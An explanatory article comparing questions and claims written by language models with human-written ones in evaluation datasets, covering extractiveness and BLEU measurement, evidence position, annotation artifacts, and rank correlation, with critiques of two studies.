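# How questions and claims written by language models differ from those written by people

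## What is compared and how it is measured

A benchmark is a collection of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and rank computer models. A training set often has the same form, but developers use it to teach a model. Until recently, people wrote most of both. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text, can now do much of this work. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, attribute the change to cost, because human writers are expensive while source texts such as news articles and scientific papers are plentiful. It is less clear whether a model's questions can replace a person's. They may be longer, follow the source's wording more closely or draw on a different part of the source, and any of these differences can change what a test score means.

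The unit of comparison is an item, which is either one question with its answer or one claim with its label. A writer produces each item from an evidence text, the passage or document that is also used to check the item. An item written by a language model is a synthetic item, and that model is its generator.

### Questions and claims

In evidence-based question answering, a model receives an evidence text and a question and must answer the question. One passage in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from Stanford, explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity", which the model must find in the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write more than 100,000 such items from Wikipedia paragraphs. Workers had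 about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The researchers encouraged hard questions, told workers to avoid the paragraph's own words, and disabled copying and pasting on the web page.

In claim verification, the model is given a statement instead of a question and has to decide whether the evidence text supports it. For example, the FEVER dataset includes the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the United States. One Wikipedia sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County and another gives that county's population rank, so together they support the claim. Other claims in the dataset are labeled "refuted" or "not enough info".

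*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) collected claims and labels in two stages. In the first, writers received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and used it to write claims, each with a single fact about the page's subject. They then altered their claims, for instance by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping in a different person or place, or making them more general. Most writers in the trials struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the team changed the interface to highlight that word and discourage its use. In the second stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled the claims and recorded the evidence.

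Generators tend to get much shorter instructions. Ashok and May's prompt for questions opens with "Given the context, come up with a question and answer pair", followed by three human-written examples from the same dataset and then the new evidence text. Their prompt for claims also specified which label the claim should have. Without that instruction, about 90% of the generated claims were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human datasets. *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used no examples, only a one-line request for a numbered list of self-contained questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. SQuAD's instructions warned crowdworkers against reusing the passage's words, but neither of these prompts included such a warning.

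### Length, extractiveness and evidence position

Researchers measure length in words, separately for questions, answers and claims. Some count tokens instead, which usually include punctuation marks. FEVER's human-written claims average 9.4 tokens.

Extractiveness is the degree to which an item reuses the wording of its evidence text. The simplest measure is the share of the item's n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words, that also occur in the evidence text. With single words this mostly picks up shared vocabulary. Longer runs are better evidence of copying. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, worked out a finer version for news summaries, and it carries over to questions and claims. Their procedure goes through the summary from left to right and marks, at each point, the longest run of words that also appears in the article. If *S* is the summary, |*S*| its length in words and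 *F* the set of copied runs *f*, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of a text's words that fall inside runs copied from the source. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of those runs divided by the number of words in the text, so one long run counts for more than several short ones with the same total length. A ten-word summary with copied runs of three and four words has a coverage of 7/10 = 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. Ashok and May measured overlap with BLEU, a score that counts shared n-grams.

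Evidence position is where the material needed to answer a question or check a claim appears in the evidence text, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. For a short answer that appears word for word, it can be calculated as the number of words before the answer divided by the number of words in the text. Longer answers and claims need another way to find the source. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM pick out the sentences relevant to each question and sorted their locations into ten equal buckets. A question that draws on several sentences has several positions, which an average would hide.

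An invented example shows the three measures at work. Take this evidence text of 40 words:

The lighthouse at Port Ellery opened in 1871. Its keeper lit the lamp by hand every evening for forty years. Fishermen complained about the oil lamp's weak beam, so in 1911 the town replaced it with an electric light.

A person might ask, "When did the lighthouse start operating?" (answer: 1871). An LLM might ask, "Why did the town replace the oil lamp with an electric light in 1911?" (answer: fishermen had complained about its weak beam).

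| Measure | Human-style question | LLM-style question |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 6 | 14 |
| Two-word runs also in the text | 1 of 5 (0.20) | 8 of 13 (0.62) |
| Coverage | 2/6 = 0.33 | 11/14 = 0.79 |
| Density | 4/6 = 0.67 | 57/14 = 4.07 |
| Evidence position | 7/40 = 0.175 | 33/40 = 0.825 |

The human-style question shares only "the lighthouse" with the text. The LLM-style question contains "the town", "in 1911" and the seven-word run "the oil lamp with an electric light". The LLM-style question scores higher on every measure of copying, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the formula. Its score is about double by coverage and six times as high by density. The result also depends on how the text is prepared. "Replace" and "replaced" count as different words here, and treating them as the same word would lengthen the copied run to ten words and raise the density to 7.43. Extractiveness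 figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same formula and prepared the text in the same way.

Also, one question asks for a date and the other for a reason. That difference in subject, more than style, could explain part of the gap in length and copying.

### Two kinds of artifact

An artifact is a regular feature of items that comes from how they were made rather than from the task itself. Artifacts can take two forms, which cause different problems.

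Suppose people and a generator each write ten claims about the lighthouse, five true and five false. Every human claim has 8 words and every generated claim has 14. The whole length distribution has shifted, but length carries no information about the label within the synthetic set, so a model given only the claims could not use it to do better than guessing. The extra length may still change the difficulty. A 14-word claim can be harder because it can hold two facts to check where an 8-word claim holds one. It can also be easier because it can repeat more of the passage's words, which lead a simple word-matching program to the right sentence. We can't tell from the word counts which effect will be larger.

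Now suppose the generator writes its true claims in 8 words and its false ones in 14, because it makes a claim false by adding an invented detail. The rule "long means false" then classifies all ten correctly without the evidence text. If one claim in each group breaks the pattern, the rule still classifies eight correctly. This is label leakage, which lets a model that cannot verify anything solve part of the test. Comparing average lengths could miss it. The synthetic claims average 11 words, so if the human ones all had 11 words too, the averages would match. Researchers have to compare lengths separately for true and false claims, or hide the evidence and see how well a model still does.

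A shift in the data can make a training set worse even if it doesn't reveal the labels. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) reports an extreme case, in which a version of BERT, an early language model, was trained only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage. It scored 37.48% on SQuAD by F1, a measure of overlap between the predicted and the correct answer, compared with 85.06% when it was trained on the same number of randomly chosen items. The model had learned to look for answers in the first sentence, but in ordinary passages they are usually elsewhere.

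### Why the human set is only a baseline

Researchers studied artifacts in human-written data before LLMs took over much of the writing. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined SNLI, a dataset for a task closely related to claim verification. Crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote one statement that had to be true given that sentence, one that might be true and one that had to be false. A simple classifier that saw only the statement picked the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Length was one clue, since half of the statements with 12 or more tokens were in the "might be true" class and about half of those with five or fewer were in the "had to be true" class. Negation was another, since workers often made a statement false by adding "nobody" or "never". The guidelines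 may have caused some of these patterns. Their sample "might be true" statement added a purpose, "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses appeared in that class across the dataset. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again finds "nobody" and "never" among the words that mark false statements in SNLI.

Human-written datasets also differ from one another in where in the passage the answer appears. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, found that answers in MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions, cluster near the start of the passage, while those in SQuAD 2.0 are spread more evenly. They suspect this is because MS MARCO's annotators chose among ten passages for a given question and may have preferred those with an early answer, whereas SQuAD's workers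 wrote questions for one passage. When the team spread the answers out by cutting each passage at a random point and swapping the two parts, search models trained on the original passages did substantially worse. Datasets also differ in how many words their questions share with the passage. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports that 53% of question words also occur in the passage for SQuAD and 46% for OneStopQA, another human-written set with questions of similar length.

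*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) defines an artifact of synthetic data as any divergence from the corresponding human data, along with other anomalous behaviour. This definition is practical because divergence is easy to measure, but it makes the human data the standard of correctness. If synthetic questions are spread evenly over a passage while human questions cluster in its opening lines, the synthetic set diverges but may well be the better test. The paper also separates first-order effects, which are differences in the data, from second-order effects, which appear when somebody uses the data. A first-order effect is a reason to look for a second-order one, but there may not be one.

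### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A difference between two sets of items is informative about their writers only if the writers had the same evidence texts, instructions and task. Ashok and May matched the evidence texts by generating one synthetic item for each human item, from the same passage. Each prompt also included three examples, which gave some indication of the human style, but the generator did not receive the guidelines given to the original writers. When workers see a warning against copying and the generator does not, the instructions may explain why the workers copy less.

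Zhang and colleagues matched the human and synthetic questions less closely. Their models wrote questions from one sample of Wikipedia paragraphs, while the human questions came from two existing datasets that used other paragraphs and had other purposes. In HotpotQA, crowdworkers had to combine facts from several paragraphs. In TriviaQA, trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions before the evidence was collected. A difference in length between the human and synthetic questions could therefore come from the paragraph, the assignment or the writer, and the design cannot separate these causes.

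*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) tested models on questions that new crowdworkers wrote about fresh Wikipedia passages, following SQuAD's procedure almost unchanged. The models scored roughly the same on the new questions as on the old ones. So when the procedure stays nearly the same, a change of crowdworkers and passages need not change scores by itself, and a large change after a language model takes over the writing would need another explanation.

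The writer's reason for asking matters too. SQuAD's workers could see the answer while they wrote. To build the dataset in *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) showed annotators only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write questions that they wanted answered and that the excerpt did not answer. A search then found an article for each question, but many of these articles did not contain an answer. Such questions are often underspecified. Somebody who asks "What is sugar made from?" may want a chemical formula or the name of a plant. The questions also share fewer words with the answer, because the writer has not read it. Clark and colleagues argue that people who write with the passage in view pick up its vocabulary and grammar, and that this overlap makes a dataset artificially easy.

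A generator with the evidence text in its prompt writes questions from that text, as a SQuAD worker does. If its questions copy more from the text than real search queries do, questions that people write from a text may also copy more, and the comparison alone cannot show that the machine causes the difference.

### Comparing two rankings

Developers often care less about the exact scores on a benchmark than about which model comes out ahead. To see whether a synthetic benchmark preserves the order from a human-written one, researchers use rank correlation, most often Spearman's coefficient ρ (rho). For *n* models, let *dᵢ* be the difference between model *i*'s ranks on the two benchmarks. If there are no ties,

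$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2)}{n^3 - n}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the models are in the same order in both lists, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation between the two orders. When models tie, researchers give each the average of the ranks they share, then compute the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

Suppose two benchmarks rank five models and disagree only about which of the top two is better. Those two models each move by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With 50 models, the same swap gives 0.9999. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) points out two weaknesses of ρ. The effect of a swap depends on the number of competitors, and a swap at the top lowers ρ as much as a swap at the bottom, although a developer who wants the best model cares mainly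 about the top.

Rankings can also change considerably even when the correlation between them looks high. *SWE-ABS* (2026) compares the ranking of 30 programming agents on a software benchmark before and after the tests were made stricter, and finds ρ = 0.79. If there are no ties, this means the agents typically moved between five and six places (root mean square). An earlier method of adding tests gave 0.98, or a little under two places.

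The coefficient depends only on how the models rank, not on their scores. If every model scored 20 points higher on the synthetic benchmark than on the human-written one, ρ would still be 1. Matching ranks are enough for choosing among the models, but they don't show whether any of them is accurate enough to use.

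## Eight human-written datasets and their GPT-3.5 counterparts

Ashok and May compared human and synthetic items across eight existing datasets, four for claim verification and four for question answering. They mainly studied training, and found that synthetic items could replace up to 90% of the human ones with little loss in performance, but that replacing the last 10% caused a larger loss. For these experiments they generated a synthetic counterpart to each human item, so the pairs also show how a model's writing differs from people's when both start from the same text.

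Ashok and May used GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, as the generator and ran checks with others. Each prompt included three human examples picked at random from the same dataset. These examples probably narrow the gap between human and generated text, because a model given three short questions may be more likely to write a short one. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and newer models may write differently.

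Pairing the items one by one keeps the mix of texts equal. If people wrote ten questions about one passage and one about another, the synthetic set also has ten about the first and one about the second. Duplicates are a particular risk, however, when several human items share a passage. A person who writes five questions in one sitting remembers the first four, but a generator that gets a separate request for each item has no access to its earlier questions and may produce the most obvious one repeatedly.

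The claim datasets are FEVER, SciFact, WANLI and Factify 1.0. The question datasets are ROPES, CoQA, QAConv and FairytaleQA. They have little in common beyond the task, and their items were created in very different ways.

| Dataset | Evidence text | Origin of the items |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Wikipedia sentences | Writers drew claims from one sentence, then altered them |
| SciFact | Abstracts of scientific papers | Annotators wrote claims from sentences in other papers that cite the abstract |
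| WANLI | Short premises, usually one sentence | GPT-3 wrote premise and statement; crowdworkers revised and labelled them |
| Factify 1.0 | News and fact-checking articles | Mostly social media posts, which the dataset's makers paired with articles |
| ROPES | A science paragraph and an invented situation | Crowdworkers wrote the situation and the questions |
| CoQA | Stories, news and other short passages | Two crowdworkers held a conversation about the passage |
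| QAConv | Emails, panel discussions and work chats | Crowdworkers wrote some questions and a model wrote others |
| FairytaleQA | Sections of children's stories | Education experts wrote questions to test comprehension |

### What differed

GPT-3.5 wrote longer questions and answers than people did, and it reused more of the evidence text's wording. People tended to draw on the start of the text, while GPT-3.5 drew on more varied parts of it.

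Ashok and May are less clear about the length of claims. They describe human and synthetic claims as comparable in length in their main text, but call the synthetic ones longer in a figure caption. Both could be defensible readings of the same chart if the gap is small. The discrepancy matters because their measure of copying is sensitive to length. The claims are the best place to look for a difference in copying if they really are equally long, but if the synthetic ones are longer, they have the same problem as the questions.

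A question can be longer without being more detailed. A language model might write "According to the passage, what was the reason that the council decided to build a bridge?" where a person would write "Why did the council build a bridge?" The first has more than twice as many words but asks for the same fact. A word count can't distinguish such padding from an added condition that narrows the question.

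### Nine claims in ten were true

GPT-3.5's tendency to write true claims does not appear in the finished synthetic sets, because Ashok and May's prompts specified the label.

The uncorrected set would have made a poor test, because a program that always answers "true" would score 90% on it, compared with between 33% and 60% on the human-written sets. Discarding surplus true claims would have been wasteful, since a developer would have to generate about 5,000 claims to collect 500 that are not true.

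The examples in the prompt seem to have done little to prevent this. If the uncorrected prompts also contained three random human claims with their labels, all three would be true about 22% of the time (0.6³) in a dataset where 60% of claims are true, and about 4% of the time in one where a third are true. So most prompts would have included at least one claim that was false or that the evidence did not settle.

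FEVER's writers were told to alter their claims, including by negating them, and the proportions in the other human sets also depend on how their makers collected and labelled the items, so these datasets don't show that people naturally write a balanced mix. A person given a passage and asked for "a claim" might well write a true one too. The 90% figure therefore comes from comparing a generator that could choose freely with people who mostly could not.

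The correction can also introduce wrong labels. In FEVER, claims were labeled after they were written, whereas in the synthetic sets GPT-3.5 is given a label and prompted to write a claim that fits it. If it is prompted for a false claim but writes one that the evidence supports, the claim goes into the dataset with the wrong label unless someone checks it.

### How BLEU locates the source of an item

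Ashok and May measured copying and evidence position with the same calculation. They split the evidence text into sentences and computed a BLEU score between the item and each sentence. The highest score was the measure of copying, and the location of the highest-scoring sentence was the evidence position.

BLEU comes from machine translation, where Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed it as a cheap substitute for human judges. It compares a candidate, the machine's translation, with one or more references, which are translations by professionals. The score combines two parts:

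$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4} \qquad\qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

Here *p*₁ is the share of the candidate's single words that also occur in the reference, *p*₂ is the same share for two-word runs, and so on up to four words. The candidate has length *c* and the reference has length *r*. The brevity penalty, *BP*, lowers the score of a candidate shorter than its reference.

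Each word of the reference can be matched only once, so that a program can't score well just by repeating common words. In an example from NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit for language processing, the candidate is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "the cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, but "the" occurs there only twice, so *p*₁ is 2/7, or 0.29.

The metric also needs a brevity penalty, because a one-word translation can have perfect precision if its word happens to be right. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), a second paper on the metric, explains that a good translation is about as long as its references, so a much shorter one has probably left something out. Candidates that are too long need no separate penalty, because their extra words already lower the precision.

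That reasoning fits translation, but not a question paired with an evidence sentence. "Who designed the bridge?" is a complete question even if the sentence with the answer has 25 words.

Ashok and May also applied BLEU to much smaller units than its designers intended. Papineni and colleagues add up the matches over a whole test set before they calculate the precisions, and they compute the brevity penalty over the whole set too, so that single sentences can vary in length. In their experiments on Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of human judges who spoke only English. But their correlations concern the overall quality of a handful of translation systems, so they don't show that BLEU can pick the right sentence for a single question.

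### Longer items get higher scores

Suppose the item is the candidate and the evidence sentence is the reference. Take a sentence of 20 words and several items that all copy at the same rate, with each of the four precisions at 0.5. The scores still differ a great deal:

| Words in the item | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
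| 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The 16-word item scores three and a half times as high as the 8-word item, although both copy half of their wording from the sentence. Even an 8-word item copied from the sentence in one piece, with every precision at 1, scores only 0.22, which is lower than the 16-word item's score.

The problem remains if the roles are swapped, with the evidence sentence as the candidate and the item as the reference. The brevity penalty disappears for any item shorter than the sentence, but the precisions now measure how much of the sentence the item covers, and a short item cannot cover much. An 8-word item copied verbatim from the same 20-word sentence scores about 0.35, and a 16-word item scores about 0.78.

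BLEU penalizes short text, and GPT-3.5's questions were longer than people's, so the penalty alone could make them look more extractive. The finding may still be true, and heavier copying would be unsurprising because GPT-3.5 wasn't told to avoid the text's wording. But the BLEU gap probably overstates the difference in the question datasets, and we can't tell by how much from the gap alone. Coverage, the measure from Grusky and colleagues, would be a better check because it doesn't penalize short text.

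Using only the best-matching sentence can also miss copying. If an item takes half its words from the second sentence and half from the fifth, the measure counts only one of the halves. If GPT-3.5 combined sentences more often than people did, the measure would understate its copying, which would work against the length effect. This problem is hard to avoid with ROPES, because its questions require a reader to apply a general statement from the science paragraph to the invented situation, and so have no single source sentence.

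### Short items and the first sentence

The four precisions are multiplied together, so a single zero makes the score zero. An item therefore needs to share at least one run of four words with a sentence to score above zero, unless the software applies smoothing, a small correction that replaces the zeros. Short questions often share no such run with the sentence. A six-word question contains only three runs of four words, while a 14-word question contains eleven. Questions also rearrange the words of a statement, which breaks up runs that would otherwise match.

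An invented passage of three sentences shows what can happen:

Marlow Bridge carries the coast road over the River Teal. A flood destroyed the first crossing in 1929. In 1931 the council hired Anna Holt to design a new bridge.

A person might ask, "Who designed the new bridge?", while an LLM might ask, "Who did the council hire in 1931 to design a new bridge after the flood?" Both questions have the same answer, which is in the third sentence.

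The long question shares "to design a new bridge" with that sentence. If capitals and punctuation are ignored, its four precisions are 9/15, 6/14, 3/13 and 2/12. It has more words than the sentence, so there is no brevity penalty, and it scores 0.32. It scores zero against the other two sentences, so the calculation correctly picks the third.

The short question shares three words with the third sentence, including one run of two words, "new bridge". It shares no run of three or four words with any sentence, so it scores zero against all three, and its evidence position depends on how the code breaks ties. If the code uses the argmax function from NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, as is common, it picks the first of the tied sentences. The question's evidence position would then be at the very start of the passage, although its answer is at the end.

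Such ties could produce an apparent preference for the opening sentence where none exists. Suppose people and the generator both choose their material evenly from ten-sentence texts, but 30% of the human items score zero on every sentence, compared with 5% of the synthetic ones. The first sentence would then collect 37% of the human items (the 30% that tie, plus a tenth of the rest) and 14.5% of the synthetic items. People would appear to favour the start and the generator would appear to spread its items more evenly, which is the pattern Ashok and May found.

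Whether this happened depends on their software and its settings. Smoothing is off by default in NLTK and in the version documented in *BLEU*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. With smoothing off, the BLEU code in the documentation of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, returns exactly zero when a run length has no match. NLTK's manual also shows a score of 0, but that score has been rounded to four decimal places. Recent versions of NLTK's code replace a zero precision with an extremely small positive number. For the short question about the bridge, this gives roughly 10⁻¹⁵⁵ for the third sentence and less than 10⁻²³¹ for the other two. These scores all look like zero in print, but a program that compares the unrounded numbers would still choose the right sentence. The definition of BLEU therefore allows the distortion, but unsmoothed scores need not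 tie, and ties need not go to the first sentence.

Smoothing helps a little. One of NLTK's methods replaces each count of zero matches with 0.1. With that setting, the short question scores slightly higher against the correct sentence, the third, than against the others, with 0.031 compared with 0.029 for the second and 0.024 for the first. The second sentence shares only the word "the" with the question, but it scores nearly as high because it has eight words instead of twelve, which makes the brevity penalty smaller.

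The penalty also favours short evidence sentences, which is another weakness of the method for short items. Take an 8-word question that has precisions of 0.5 with a 20-word sentence and 0.2 with a 10-word sentence. It scores 0.11 against the long sentence and 0.16 against the short one, so the calculation picks the sentence with much less overlap. This error would not always push the position towards the start, because the short sentences in a chat or a story could be anywhere.

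Ashok and May's finding about position has some outside support, since a separate comparison also finds that people favour the start of a text. Two simple checks would show how much BLEU contributes to the finding. We could count the human and synthetic items whose best score is zero, and we could break ties at random to see whether the human preference for the start remains.

### How human the human items are

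Some of the differences may also come from the human datasets, most clearly from CoQA. Each CoQA conversation is a series of questions about one passage, and the series tends to move through the passage from beginning to end. Ashok and May used only the first question of each conversation, which is reasonable because later questions, such as "Where?" or "What did she do then?", often make no sense alone. But the first question is also the one most likely to concern the opening lines. GPT-3.5 was not starting a conversation, so it had less reason to begin there. In this dataset, a human preference for the start of the passage therefore reflects the selection of questions more than how people choose what to ask. Repeating the comparison without CoQA would show how much the overall pattern depends on it.

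CoQA's procedure also affects copying. When a questioner typed a word that was already in the passage, the interface suggested a paraphrase, but GPT-3.5 received no such suggestions.

Two of the eight human-written datasets, WANLI and QAConv, are partly machine-written. For WANLI, GPT-3 wrote new pairs of sentences modelled on existing ones, and crowdworkers then revised and labelled them. Even the evidence texts are therefore machine-written, and the dataset compares the edited output of an older model with the output of a newer one from the same company. For QAConv, a model produced some of the questions and people checked them. If GPT-3.5 shares habits with these earlier models, both datasets would make the gap between people and machines look smaller than it is, so a small difference in either one is weak evidence that people and LLMs write alike. WANLI also provides almost no information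 about evidence position, because each premise is only one sentence long.

Ashok and May list QAConv among their datasets in the text, but their tables have NarrativeQA in its place. NarrativeQA is a different dataset, for which crowdworkers wrote questions about books and film scripts after reading a summary. The tables may simply be mislabeled. But questions about a plot summary could easily differ in length and wording from questions about an email thread, so the figures in those rows are hard to use until it is clear which dataset they describe.

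In the claim datasets, GPT-3.5 always wrote from the evidence text, but many of the human writers did not. SciFact's annotators wrote from a sentence in another paper that cited the abstract later used as evidence. Most of Factify's claims began as posts published for other reasons. Because these writers weren't working from the evidence text, they had no opportunity to copy from it. As with real search queries, heavier copying by GPT-3.5 would therefore not by itself show that it is more inclined to copy than people are.

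FairytaleQA comes closest to a like-for-like comparison, because people wrote its questions from the story section that serves as evidence and didn't have to follow the order of a conversation. But the writers were education experts testing particular comprehension skills in children, and GPT-3.5 was given only three examples to indicate that purpose.

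## Questions from Wikipedia paragraphs and from longer documents

Ashok and May used one older generator and put three human-written examples in every prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested four newer models without examples, so their results better reflect how a model writes when nobody specifies a style.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 all received the same 256 Wikipedia paragraphs with their section titles. Each paragraph had about 140 words in five or six sentences. Each model wrote four questions per paragraph, or 1,024 in total. The human questions came from HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

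| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity or attribution | 34.2% | 39.7% | 12.9% | 9.3% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Specific fact or figure | 10.5% | 9.5% | 30.5% | 18.3% | 28.6% | 21.0% |
| Descriptive | 3.0% | 1.5% | 27.1% | 44.7% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Event or outcome | 0.2% | 0.8% | 11.9% | 13.8% | 9.6% | 14.1% |
| Comparison or verification | 0.2% | 13.2% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
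| Mean question length in words (standard deviation) | 14.0 (6.5) | 18.0 (10.0) | 23.6 (5.6) | 17.6 (4.0) | 15.3 (3.6) | 16.7 (4.0) |
| Mean answer length in words | 2.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 10.4 |

The table omits some question types. In its last row, the human columns give the length of the gold answers (those the dataset records as correct), while the model columns give the length of model-written answers after shortening.

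### What the questions ask for

Earlier work sorted questions by their first word, which puts "What year did the bridge open?" and "What led the town to build a bridge?" in the same group. Zhang and colleagues wanted categories that reflect content, so they had an LLM group a mixture of human and generated questions, refined the groups by hand into ten types, and had GPT-4o assign every question to a type. One type is the descriptive question, which asks for an explanation or characterization, often of how or why something is the way it is.

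The largest difference is in descriptive questions, which made up between 27% and 45% of the generated questions, compared with 1.5% of HotpotQA and 3% of TriviaQA. People asked who did something or who created a work far more often than the models did. The choice of prompt seems to matter little, at least among similar prompts. Across three wordings, no model's share of descriptive questions changed by more than about five percentage points.

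But neither human dataset had much room for descriptive questions. Both need short answers because researchers usually score models by checking whether their answers match the recorded ones. A question like "How did the railway change the town?" may be natural to ask, but it has no single short answer, so it would suit neither dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the many questions about identity reflect the social nature of human curiosity, but the format explains them equally well, since a person's name is short and easy to check. HotpotQA's comparison and verification questions also result from its instructions, which required workers to combine facts. A better test of human preference would use people who were free to ask for explanations, such as the education experts who wrote FairytaleQA.

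In *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, Jung, Mun and colleagues compared models with people on Reddit, which has no such format. They classified questions by social purpose and found that six families of models concentrated on a narrower range of types than people did. In the Wikipedia comparison, the models favoured different types from people but concentrated on their favourites about as much. The two most common types make up 58% to 63% of each model's questions, compared with 55% in HotpotQA and 69% in TriviaQA.

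### Similar length, less variety

All four models wrote longer questions on average than those in TriviaQA, but three wrote slightly shorter ones than those in HotpotQA. This result is weaker than that of Ashok and May, who found that GPT-3.5 wrote longer questions than people.

Llama 3.3 may be the exception, but its figure is doubtful. The main results give a mean question length of 23.6 words, while the appendix gives 18.5 for what appears to be the same prompt. The means for the other three models are identical in both. Two paraphrased prompts gave Llama means of 17.4 and 17.3, so 18.5 looks more plausible. If it is correct, Llama's questions are about as long as HotpotQA's, and the finding that Llama writes longer questions than the other models mostly disappears.

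The difference in the spread of question lengths is more reliable. The standard deviation was between 3.6 and 5.6 words for each model, compared with 6.5 for TriviaQA and 10.0 for HotpotQA. Some of this could come from pooling, because each synthetic set has one writer while the human datasets have many, and combining writers who favor different lengths increases the spread even if each writer is consistent. But pooling the questions of all four models would still give a standard deviation of only 4.2 or 5.4 words, depending on which Llama figure is right. The models therefore vary less even as a group, although four models given the same prompt are hardly equivalent to a crowd of workers.

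### The shortest sufficient answer

A short question such as "Why did Rome fall?" can need a long answer, so Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure the shortest answer that would do. An LLM first answered each question with the paragraph provided, and GPT-4o rated the answer from 0 to 5. The LLM then wrote shorter versions, one when asked to be very concise and others limited to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 words. The researchers counted a shorter version as sufficient if it received the same rating as the original.

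The original answers averaged 24 to 35 words, and the shortened ones 7 to 14. Gold answers in the human datasets averaged about 2 words. The procedure probably exaggerates this gap, so the lengths don't show that the models' questions require several times as much information.

One reason is the rating scale, which gives 3 points to an answer that is "correct but lacks depth" and 5 to one that is fully accurate and detailed. If the question is "Who designed the new bridge?", an original answer that names Anna Holt and adds that the council hired her in 1931 might get a 5. The shortened answer "Anna Holt" is complete but might get a 3 for lacking detail, and the procedure would then reject it. The results suggest that something like this happened. For GPT-4o's questions about people, places, categories and specific facts, shortened answers still averaged 6.8 words, although a name or a number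 rarely needs that many.

Answer lengths were also very uneven. Llama's shortened answers had a mean of 7.3 words and a standard deviation of 12.6, which is only possible if most were short and a minority were very long. A median would have been more informative than the mean.

The gold answers never went through this procedure. A fair comparison would have an LLM answer the HotpotQA questions and shorten those answers in the same way. Until someone does this, the comparison within a single model is more trustworthy. The shortened answers to GPT-4o's descriptive, event and ordering questions were 13.9 words long, about twice the 6.8 words for its factual questions. Both figures come from the same generator and procedure, so the preference for descriptive questions does seem to produce longer answers.

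Much of this depends on GPT-4o as a judge. The researchers compared its answer ratings with 300 manual ones and found a correlation of 0.76, which is fairly good agreement, but GPT-4o could still misrate individual answers. They report no such check for the question types or the choice of source sentences. GPT-4o was also one of the four generators, but its ratings of answers to its own questions did not differ clearly from its ratings of answers to the other generators' questions.

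By the same ratings, the LLM failed on about a quarter of the generated questions when it had to answer from memory, without the paragraph. This was a higher rate than for HotpotQA, so the generated questions may better test whether a model uses the text. But the difference could also come from the choice of paragraphs. HotpotQA uses the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which tend to contain the best-known facts, while the generated questions were based on paragraphs from all parts of an article.

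### Where in the paragraph the answer lies

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick out the smallest set of relevant source sentences for each question. They left TriviaQA out of this analysis because its source texts have a different format.

Human questions drew on 31% of the sentences on average, and generated ones on 27% to 30%. That is about two sentences for a HotpotQA question and a little over one and a half for a generated one. The difference is surprisingly small given the task HotpotQA gave its writers.

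The positions differed more. HotpotQA's questions clustered at the beginning of the text, whereas the models' questions were spread evenly, with a slight dip at both ends. This agrees with the pattern Ashok and May found with BLEU. Tied scores can't explain the difference, and a judge's bias towards early sentences would not easily explain it either, since GPT-4o judged both sets.

The texts may still explain part of it. An opening paragraph usually begins by stating who or what its subject is, and a question that links two articles often needs that information. A paragraph from the middle of an article has no such sentence. Zhang and colleagues themselves suspect that the way HotpotQA's makers collected the questions caused the clustering.

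The generated questions may be evenly spread because each model wrote four of them in one list. If each question uses 1.5 to 1.7 sentences, four questions use six or seven, and the average paragraph has only 5.6. A model that avoids asking the same thing twice therefore has to use most of the paragraph, even if it would always ask about the first sentence when asked for a single question. Comparing only the first question in each list would show whether the models prefer the start of the paragraph.

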